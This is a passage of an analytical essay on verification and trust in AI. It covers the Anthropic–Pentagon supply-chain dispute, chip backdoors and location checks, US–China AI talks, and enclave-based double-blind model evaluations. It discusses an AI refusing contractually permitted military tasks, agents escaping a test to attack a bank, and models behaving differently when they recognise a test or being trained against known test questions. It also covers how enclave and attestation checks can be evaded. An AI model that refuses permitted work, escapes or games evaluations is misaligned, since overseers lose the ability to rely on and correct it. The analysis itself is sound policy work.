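The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government, argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier does not intend sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Two of the three judges seemed to share this worry when they heard the case in May. Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

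On 25 September Katsas and Rao ruled for the government. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". They held that the definition of a supply chain risk under this statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain things. Katsas wrote that the Department could therefore reasonably fear that the company might design Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered necessary and permitted by the contract.

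Katsas's point is consistent with Ramasamy's evidence, because Anthropic shapes the model before delivery but cannot access it once it is on the Department's computers.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the other statute. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved.

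| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes, under § 3252 | No, under § 4713 |
| What do the refusals at the CDC show? | A problem without malice, which Anthropic addressed | That Claude might refuse during an operation |
| Why did the Department exclude Anthropic? | Mainly because of its public criticism | Because it refused a contract term |
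| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, it had one afterwards |

The two courts also understood the question about a military operation differently. Judge Lin described it as a comment one executive had made for unknown reasons. According to Steptoe's summary of the D.C. ruling, Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. If the company did take that position, the fear of a refusal was much better founded than Judge Lin's account suggests. But Michael himself wrote in his memorandum that the terms clearly permitted the use.

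Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read § 4713 as requiring the same malicious intent as § 3252, and would have found the exclusion unlawful because the Department had not shown such intent. The majority's reading lets the Department use § 4713 against a well-meaning company whose product might fail it, whereas Henderson's would limit the Department to ordinary purchasing decisions in such a case.

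Both courts agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but disagreed about whether they caused the exclusion. The timing doesn't settle this, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticised the Department in the same statement, a day before the orders. A supplier that had refused the term without commenting publicly would be a useful comparison, but no such case is known. The orders support Judge Lin's view, because in them Hegseth and Trump attacked the company's ideology as well as its contract terms. But Hegseth's ultimatum had made the exclusion depend on whether Anthropic accepted the clause, which supports the majority's view.

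The rulings also differ in scope. The D.C. decision lets the Department remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Department. It does not bar the company from the rest of the government or revive Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, which the government conceded had no legal basis. Steptoe notes that the Department had not yet published the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

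On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then. Congress may also change the rules. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill under discussion in July would forbid the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms.

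### OpenAI's agreement with the Department

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Department. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted one. In his internal memo, Amodei mentioned a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on. He dismissed it as "safety theater" and called much of what they had said about the deal "straight up lies".

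Amodei was writing about a competitor that had just won his customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about what the agreement contains. Judge Lin did not need to examine its terms and wrote only that the two parties had "allegedly" agreed on the layer. Her ruling therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI got the protections Anthropic had asked for, or how either party would check that the other was keeping its word.

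Anthropic had asked the Department for a promise that it could not check, whereas a safety layer, software that screens requests, could block forbidden ones automatically without OpenAI having to read the Department's prompts. The layer's value would depend on whether it could recognise surveillance split into harmless-looking questions, and above all on who controlled it. If OpenAI did, the Department would have accepted from OpenAI the kind of technical control that it feared from Anthropic. The Department could switch off a layer that it controlled itself, so OpenAI would have to trust the Department much as Anthropic had to.

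Either arrangement could be reasonable. A customer may prefer a technical limit it has tested to a contractual limit the supplier will interpret later, and a developer may think it can do more good inside the Department than outside. But the agreement isn't good evidence that only Anthropic had worries. Hegseth had said that other suppliers never raised them, but employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

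### What checks could have settled

An independent engineer could have settled the question of remote control in a few days by examining how the Department runs Claude. The Department could have arranged this before 27 February, when a correct answer might still have affected the decision. Instead the facts came out in court, after Hegseth had publicly called his decision final and could no longer change his mind without embarrassment.

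Checks could also have reduced Anthropic's fear about how the Department was using Claude. Claude Gov already gave each prompt a risk score. An inspector with a security clearance could have examined a sample of the high-scoring prompts and told Anthropic only whether the Department had kept to the two restrictions. Attestation, in which hardware produces a signed record of the code it is running, could have confirmed that the monitored version was the one in use.

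Such an arrangement would have faced the transparency-security trade-off that troubled arms inspectors, because prompts about a military operation could reveal its targets and methods. The two sides would also have had to agree on how many Americans an analyst could investigate before it counted as "mass" surveillance. And a clean report on Claude would not have covered what the Department was doing with other companies' models. Anthropic might have accepted this limitation, since it was asking for control only over the use of its own product.

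However, neither side could verify what the other would decide in the future. The Department might use a log to show that it had never used Claude for mass surveillance, but it could not show what a later secretary would order or what Congress would make lawful. "Any lawful use" includes whatever the law later allows, so Anthropic would have been agreeing to uses that nobody could yet describe. Amodei could confirm that he did not object to a past operation, but he could not prove that his company would never object to a future one.

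The two sides could have limited the damage from a future refusal without predicting it. Because a deployed model does not change, Anthropic could have promised to let the Department keep running, for a fixed period after a dispute, any version it had already accepted. The Department could have kept a second supplier ready. Trump and Hegseth relied on something similar. After calling Anthropic a threat to national security, both expected it to keep providing Claude for up to six months.

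The damage to Anthropic would have been harder to limit. A company can end a contract when a customer breaks it, but it must first learn of the breach, and even then a model it cannot switch off would keep working. Anthropic had no control over Claude once it was deployed, which should have reassured the Department but was also why the company needed to settle the limits in advance.

### A spiral or a conflict over who decides

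The dispute had some features of a spiral. Michael took a proposal for handling exceptions as a demand for a veto, and a question about one operation as a sign of hostility. When Anthropic explained its position in public, Michael concluded that the company was exploiting the negotiations for publicity. The government's threats then gave Anthropic new reasons to worry about how officials would use an unrestricted model.

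Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main cause of the dispute, since better information did not calm it. The Department continued to defend the exclusion after learning that Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model. The two sides also understood each other's demands well. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but rejected its terms at the same meeting. Amodei accepted that military decisions belonged to the Department, but not that his company had to provide the means for all of them.

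The two sides disagreed over who decides how the military may use a private company's model, and they would have disagreed even if each had been certain of the other's good faith. If the Department had no plans for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the restrictions would not have blocked anything it intended to do at the time, but it could still have objected to a company setting limits that Congress had not. Anthropic could have trusted every official it dealt with and still refused to give their successors unlimited use of Claude.

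The Department has the stronger claim to decide how the United States fights, because its leaders answer to an elected president and to Congress. Anthropic has a strong claim to decide what it sells, and it knows more than its customers about where its models fail. Ordinary contract law accommodates both claims, because a customer can refuse the company's terms, in which case the company loses the sale. Amodei accepted that outcome when he offered to help with the transition.

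A conflict over who decides explains the end of the contract, but not the attempt to bar Anthropic from business unrelated to the military. Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Someone more sympathetic to the Department could see the orders as a warning to other suppliers not to bargain over military operations. On either view, the orders were partly a message to other AI companies.

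Judge Lin also cited AI employees and trade associations who feared that the orders would discourage companies from discussing the limits of their technology. A developer that finds its model unreliable in combat now has to consider how the Department will react to the news. It might mention the problem in private, or accept the contract and hope the problem never arises. The Department would then have fewer disputes with its suppliers but know less about the models it uses in war.

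## Nvidia's chips and the US-China talks on AI

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude after selling it. China had already raised a similar fear about Nvidia. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device. The suspicion came partly from American proposals to verify where exported chips were.

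### How a chip can show where it is

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers bring some in through other countries. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. On 23 July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea.

One method measures how fast a chip answers. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, so that no other computer can answer in its place, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, then:

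distance ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

Suppose a company says its chips are in southern Malaysia, close to a server in Singapore. A reply within 4 milliseconds puts a chip at most 600 kilometres from the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would need about 13 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can't appear closer to the server than it is.

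A slow reply proves little about where a chip is. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds could have come from up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes Shenzhen, but a congested network could also have delayed a reply from Malaysia. A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled or merely be offline. Suppose smugglers have taken 20 of every 1,000 exported chips and disconnected them all, and 5 per cent of the other chips are offline for innocent reasons. Only 29 per cent of the silent chips would be smuggled, so silence would justify a visit to the data centre but not a fine.

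Even a fast reply shows only that the key is nearby. Someone who managed to extract the key could leave it in Malaysia and run the chip in China. The check also can't show who is using the chip, since a Chinese company could rent it over the internet without moving it.

### The summons over the H20

The exporting country sees a location check as a safeguard against smuggling, but to the buyer it means that the chip responds to a foreign server and could help a foreign government map the buyer's data centres. Some American proposals went beyond checking location. Representative Bill Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

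China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia on 31 July, eight days after the AI Action Plan appeared. The agency cited the American calls for tracking, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It asked the company for an explanation and supporting documents, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The following week its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either, and should not, because hackers could exploit them. He was arguing against Washington's proposals as much as Beijing's accusation. The denial committed Nvidia to some extent to keeping backdoors out, since customers everywhere would punish the company if somebody found one. But Nvidia could not promise that Congress would never order one.

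Beijing soon had another reason for suspicion. In August, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. This showed that Washington was willing to hide devices in American products, although the trackers were not part of the chips.

The summons may also have had a commercial motive. China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and its officials discouraged them from buying the H20 and then, according to press reports, another Nvidia chip. Fear of backdoors and a wish to help Chinese chipmakers would each have been a reason to summon Nvidia, so the summons is weak evidence of which motive mattered more.

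In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that uses the delay in a chip's replies to estimate its location. The software would come first to a newer generation of chips than the H20. Customers would choose whether to install it, which makes it less alarming to honest buyers, but smugglers won't install it.

The same month, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Because the United States would profit from the sales, the offer was weak evidence of goodwill. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on overseas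 data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, a practice that location checks would not have stopped.

By then Nvidia also faced suspicion at home. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down that month after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign ministry had called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Whether or not the accusations were true, neither government was likely to accept Nvidia's word as a guarantee to the other.

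### What Beijing could have checked

Beijing would have had to check the software, the messages it sent and the chip itself to be sure that a location feature did nothing else. Nvidia could have let Chinese engineers read the source code and build the program themselves. Attestation could then have confirmed that the chip was running the version they had built. But Nvidia's hardware would have produced the attestation, so Beijing would still have depended on the company it suspected.

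The messages are easier to control, because Chinese operators own the cables. They could install a gateway that let through one short question and one short answer a day and blocked everything else. A chip could still hide a little information in its answer by choosing among several valid signatures, so the two sides would need a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each number. The chip could then leak information only by varying how long it took to answer, and it would be very hard to get a shutdown command through the gateway.

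Checking the chip is much harder. Engineers can strip a sample layer by layer and photograph its circuits, but it contains tens of billions of transistors. They would also need Nvidia's designs for comparison, and handing those over raises the same trade-off between transparency and security that limited arms inspections. A hidden switch could also be set to act on a certain date without receiving any message. Beijing could therefore have become fairly confident that nobody was controlling the chips remotely, but less confident that nobody had deliberately built in a fault.

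### The September agreement

The two governments discussed AI safeguards at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and each side took the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. Bessent attributed China's interest to the American lead in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Chinese state media and commentators later said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

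Trump called fears of human extinction from AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state-backed media similarly accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Even so, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, and the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describe the dialogue and the channel in almost the same terms.

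The US and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. The fact sheet claims both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua called it artificial intelligence, and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

The governments also disagreed about the dialogue's purpose. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said it must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology. The agreement is loose enough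 to fit both views, which may have made it easier to reach.

The incident channel was just as loosely defined. The fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

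These details determine how far an alert should be believed. Suppose an American company's agents escape during a test and attack a Chinese bank. A warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war, but a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. The warning would be more convincing if it arrived before the bank noticed anything and included instructions for stopping the agents. Sending that information would help a government contain an accident but would undermine an attack it wanted to succeed. Early and useful alerts are therefore costly signals in the sense used earlier.

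Bessent set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

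### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. The leaders did put their position on nuclear war in writing, issuing a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

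Without a text, nobody outside the talks knows how much the understanding covers. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" but also said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing one target, but the second might not. The parties can also comply in form only, for example by involving an officer who approves every recommendation in two seconds and so hardly controls the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

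The parts of the talks differ in how well each government could check them:

| Subject | What the other side could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Whether officials meet and answer questions | Whether they change anything at home |
| Incident channel | Whether test calls get a reply, and whether known incidents led to alerts | Incidents that nobody outside discovers |
| Testing practices | Whether a method works on its own models | Whether the other side uses it before release |
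| Human control of military AI | Published rules and some exercises | What happens in a secret command centre during a war |

The easiest things to verify reveal the least about intentions. Even a hostile government, for example, would answer test calls. Its record of alerts would be more informative, especially if it reported embarrassing incidents that the other side was unlikely to discover.

IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare stronger verification. It proposes testing tools on custom hardware and building a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. It also recommends tighter chip controls and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor computing power without the other side's help. Each proposal can be defended separately, but Beijing would see the same government offering joint verification while improving its spying, and might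 conclude that the offer was part of that effort.

### Restraint without an agreement

A country could instead try to reassure a rival by limiting itself. Patell and Guest study this option for a United States that might gain an overwhelming lead in AI. They worry that a rival could start a war to prevent that lead. Of the four kinds of costly signal, they are more hopeful about public pledges and refundable deposits, which penalise a broken promise, than about sunk or instalment costs, which an aggressive country would also incur.

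Developers could also try to remove the option of aggression by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. This would send some signal even if officials could get around it. The guarantee would be much stronger if every American model reliably refused to help destroy another state, but nobody can yet build such models. Even then, a model might help design a successor without the restriction, or make discoveries that people could turn into weapons themselves.

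The signal does not have to convince a rival completely. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the United States used AI to destroy it, and 15 from a war that would certainly remove the danger. If American dominance were certain, the rival would hold back only if it put the chance of such aggression below 15 per cent. Suppose instead that it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring such dominance, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it first. It would then hold back as long as it put the chance of aggression below 60 per cent. Patell and Guest argue on similar grounds that restraint is more practical when a rival is uncertain or expects to catch up eventually.

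AI companies affect these estimates whether they want to or not. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. When a company boasts about its lead, it can therefore undo some of a government's reassurance.

Patell and Guest defend restraint against the possible objection that it only gives ground to an adversary. They argue that its purpose is to protect the United States from a very expensive war, and that any benefit to the rival is incidental. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this meant giving up some ability to win a nuclear war.

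This answers the complaint that reassuring a rival does it a favour, but restraint can still leave a country worse off. Blocking dangerous abilities in AI systems could also block useful science, and a rival that sees restraint as weakness may press harder. A government can reduce that risk by starting with steps that would benefit it even if the rival remained suspicious. For example, the United States would benefit from warning another country about a runaway AI system, because the system could attack American computers next.

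## Checking a claim without revealing the secret behind it

A human inspector remembers what she sees, which is one reason even a state with no forbidden weapons may refuse inspections. A computer program can do some of an inspector's work and then delete everything except the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that both sides can read every byte of the program beforehand, which nobody can do with a person. An overseer could use such a program to test a developer's secret model without getting a copy of the model or showing the developer the questions.

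### The pilot with Anthropic and the British institute

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried out the idea with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues from all three organisations explain that Anthropic wanted to protect its unreleased models, and the institute wanted to protect its confidential test questions. The trial used public substitutes for both. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, replaced the institute's questions.

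Each organisation put its stand-in on its own server, along with a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write a program to run the model on the questions, and attached rules about what data the program could use and who would get the results. Staff at both organisations then read and signed all the code. The program ran on a protected machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. Only the researcher who had started the test received the results, and the machine then shut down.

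The process took 28 minutes. The computers took 71 seconds to transfer the data, run the test and return the results. The participants spent the other 27 minutes agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on one call and had only five rows of data to discuss.

The pilot showed that two organisations could approve a program together and run it on protected hardware. It couldn't show that either organisation would trust the method with a real secret, and it left the model's internal design visible to the researcher. OpenMined later conceded, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the pilot had missed the central milestone of protecting both sides' actual confidential material. Harack's claim that the approach "could be applied at scale today" therefore goes beyond what the pilot showed.

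### How a protected machine convinces both sides

Confidential computing lets customers process data on a rented machine without the machine's owner being able to read the data. While a program runs in the protected part of the machine, called a secure enclave, the chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key that no software can read.

The customers also need to know what the enclave is running, and for this they use attestation. At the factory, the maker burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The maker also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how two parties can build a shared test on this basis:

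1. Both sides read the program and approve it. They build it from its source code and calculate its fingerprint, a long number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
2. One side starts the enclave. As the machine loads each layer of software, it measures that layer by calculating its fingerprint. The enclave also creates a fresh pair of keys for receiving encrypted data.
3. Each side sends the enclave a random number. The enclave replies with a report containing that number, the fingerprints and its new public key, and the hardware signs the report.
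4. Each side checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the fingerprints against the ones it expected. The random number shows that the report is not an old one. If anything fails to match, that side sends nothing.
5. If everything matches, each side encrypts its secret so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.
6. The enclave runs the program, releases the agreed result and deletes the rest.

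Suppose a testing institute has written 1,000 secret questions to test whether a model will help with cyberattacks, and a developer has an unreleased model with 30 billion weights. The institute keeps its questions secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to refuse just those questions. An approved program puts each question to the model, classifies each answer as a refusal or not, and counts the refusals. Both sides receive only the total, "970 out of 1,000".

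The result is too short to carry much else out of the enclave. A score from 0 to 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it conveys at most about 10 bits of information. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 480 billion bits. Even if the institute had hidden code in the program to encode the weights in the score, it would need 48 billion runs to copy the model. But a small secret, such as whether the developer trained the model on a particular book, could fit into a single score, so both sides still have to read the program carefully.

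The developer can't see which 30 questions its model failed, and the institute can't check whether the program graded the answers sensibly. The two sides could agree to release a little more, such as a score for each type of attack.

### A test with real secrets

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners reported the first test of this kind in which both sides had secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI developers, tested it with questions that the benchmarking group MLCommons had never shown to any model. The questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

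Google stood to gain from being unable to see the test questions, because outsiders trust a good score less if the model might have seen the test. It could already answer that suspicion with contracts and promises not to log questions, which have long kept outside tests confidential, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The enclave replaced those promises with something AVERI could partly check, so its value depends on how much an evaluator doubted the promises.

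The model's answers left the enclave, and AVERI decrypted them for its staff to grade. This avoids the need for an automatic grader but gives the evaluator much more information about the model than a score alone would. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

This time the developer's code was also secret, so AVERI could not read all of it. Trask and colleagues propose breaking the code into publicly known elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. The developer blacks out the sensitive parts, and a tool confirms that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. An evaluator can then safely approve the code without reading those parts.

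Google's model did not fit the scheme because it relied on proprietary operations that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because each build includes a private signing key. Google published the expected fingerprints, and outsiders had validated the process that produces the builds. This provides some assurance, but less than the first step above requires.

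Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps, but their report is the participants' own account, and half of its thirty authors list Google as an affiliation.

### What each side still has to trust

Both sides depend on the hardware maker. If its secret keys leaked, a thief could forge a report from an enclave that did not exist. Researchers have also found ways to extract data from earlier secure chips, for example by causing faults in them. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the guarantees would require a cloud company and a hardware maker to collude, and that a user who thinks this unlikely can be very confident in the guarantees. But in the 2026 test, Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its services signed and checked the attestation reports. AVERI therefore had fewer independent parties to rely on than Trask and colleagues assume.

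Harack thinks the protection is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

A valid signature shows only which program ran, so the program also has to be correct. If it mistakes evasive but harmful answers for refusals, the score will be wrong even though the signature is valid. Flaws can also weaken the secrecy. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in an enclave system that WhatsApp had built to process messages with AI (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

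Even a flawless test covers only the model the developer put in the enclave, and customers might be using a different one. To rule this out, the enclave could release a fingerprint of the weights it tested, and the computers that serve customers could also run in enclaves and report the same fingerprint. Developers have their own reasons for doing this. Anthropic, for example, has described how confidential computing could help protect its weights from theft and keep its users' data private. But any update changes the fingerprint, so a model updated monthly would need a new test each time. Identical weights can also behave differently if the model recognises that it is being tested, or if the developer changes the filters around it.

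An enclave also provides no evidence about what runs on other computers. The developer in the example might be training a far more dangerous model in the next building, and the score of 970 would still be genuine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't depend on a trusted chip. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball and want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ, without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers should convince your friend that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know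 which one is red.

A developer could do something similar with its model. It would publish a fingerprint of the weights, run the model on test questions and release the answers with a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave them. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. If the developer also attached a proof to each answer it sent to customers, they could confirm that they were using the model that had passed the test.

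The main obstacle is the computing required. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, and the amount grows with the model's size. An enclave slows the work by less than 5 per cent, according to Nvidia figures cited by Trask and colleagues. The developer also has to see the questions to run the model on them, so an ordinary zero-knowledge proof protects the developer's secret but not the institute's. Other cryptographic methods can hide both but need even more computing. For now, zero-knowledge proofs suit small calculations between parties with no hardware maker they both trust.

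Enclaves are also limited in the size of model they can handle. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety tests in enclaves, noted that the protection did not yet work across several AI chips at once. The 2026 test ran on a single H100, but the largest models need many chips. Trask and colleagues list encrypted clusters of chips as their next step.

### Inspecting whole data centres

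To find out what else a developer or a country is computing, an overseer has to look beyond a single enclave. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector without special tools can learn essentially nothing about what a computer is calculating, even from the same room.

Harack, Trager and colleagues propose two such tools in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report published through the initiative. The first is simple, single-purpose hardware in each data centre that records fingerprints of the work as it happens. The second is a neutral data centre that both sides have checked and guard together. When a country wants to prove that it followed the rules, it brings the original data there. The neutral machines confirm that the data match the recorded fingerprints, run the agreed checks and release only the verdict. The country cannot substitute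 less incriminating data, because the fingerprints would not match.

If checking everything took too long, the overseer could check a random sample of records. Suppose a country ran 1,000 large jobs and 10 of them broke the rules. Checking 100 would give the overseer a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 10, and checking 300 would give a 97 per cent chance.

The fingerprints cover only machines that have the recording hardware. Finding other machines requires satellites, intelligence work or records of electricity and chip sales, as finding undeclared missile bases did. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would make the search harder because an overseer could not concentrate on the few biggest sites.

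Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could do so after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even then, because weapons move around and armies don't want foreigners examining them. Agreements to pool resources for a shared project are already verifiable, since the members of a joint institution can see what it does with their money and chips. These are expert estimates about equipment not yet built, and Harack and colleagues deliberately based them on pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

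An enclave is currently the practical choice for a commercial model small enough to fit on one protected chip. A treaty between rivals who don't trust each other or each other's chipmakers would need something closer to the neutral data centre.

### Brundage's case for showing that AI is benign

*Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay Miles Brundage wrote before the 2024 American election, explains why such tools matter. Brundage, who heads AVERI and earlier led policy research at OpenAI, argues that companies and armies will neglect safety if they fear that less careful rivals will overtake them. If each could see that the others were taking precautions, all of them could be more careful with less fear of being overtaken. The reasoning is the same as in the security dilemma, and better evidence is the way out.

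Brundage's definition of "benign" is more demanding than the one in the trust games described earlier, where it meant only a preference for cooperating with a cooperative partner. He wants outsiders to be highly confident that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one or let them steal the means. They should also be highly confident that what it says about its risks and about how people use its technology is complete and accurate, that it has no present plan to harm others deliberately, and that if this changed, there would be visible signs early enough for others to act.

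An enclave test can show that a reported score is accurate, but not that the developer has reported every bad score. Brundage therefore combines technical checks with close tracking of AI chips and rewards for whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims. His examples include a secret data centre built with smuggled chips and a company that shows auditors the wrong model, both of which an insider could reveal but an enclave could not.

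Brundage also calls for prominent trial runs modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. The 2026 test of Gemini, with AVERI as a partner, is a small example. He wrote that no test companies had allowed before releasing a model had yet come anywhere near his standard.

Proof of a developer's conduct does not prove its intentions. A developer that plans to abandon its safeguards next year can pass every test this year without cheating. Brundage's requirement of early warning partly addresses this problem, because an overseer can tolerate some doubt about a developer's plans if it would have time to respond to a change. If turning a data centre to a forbidden use took six months and the overseer checked it every month, the overseer would have about five months' notice. But a developer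 could switch off a filter in an afternoon. Verification therefore offers more reassurance about slow, visible activities, such as training a very large model, than about how a developer will use a model it already has.

Brundage acknowledges other limits. An army may want its AI to look threatening in order to deter an enemy, and a party may find that a convincing signal would restrict its freedom to act too much.

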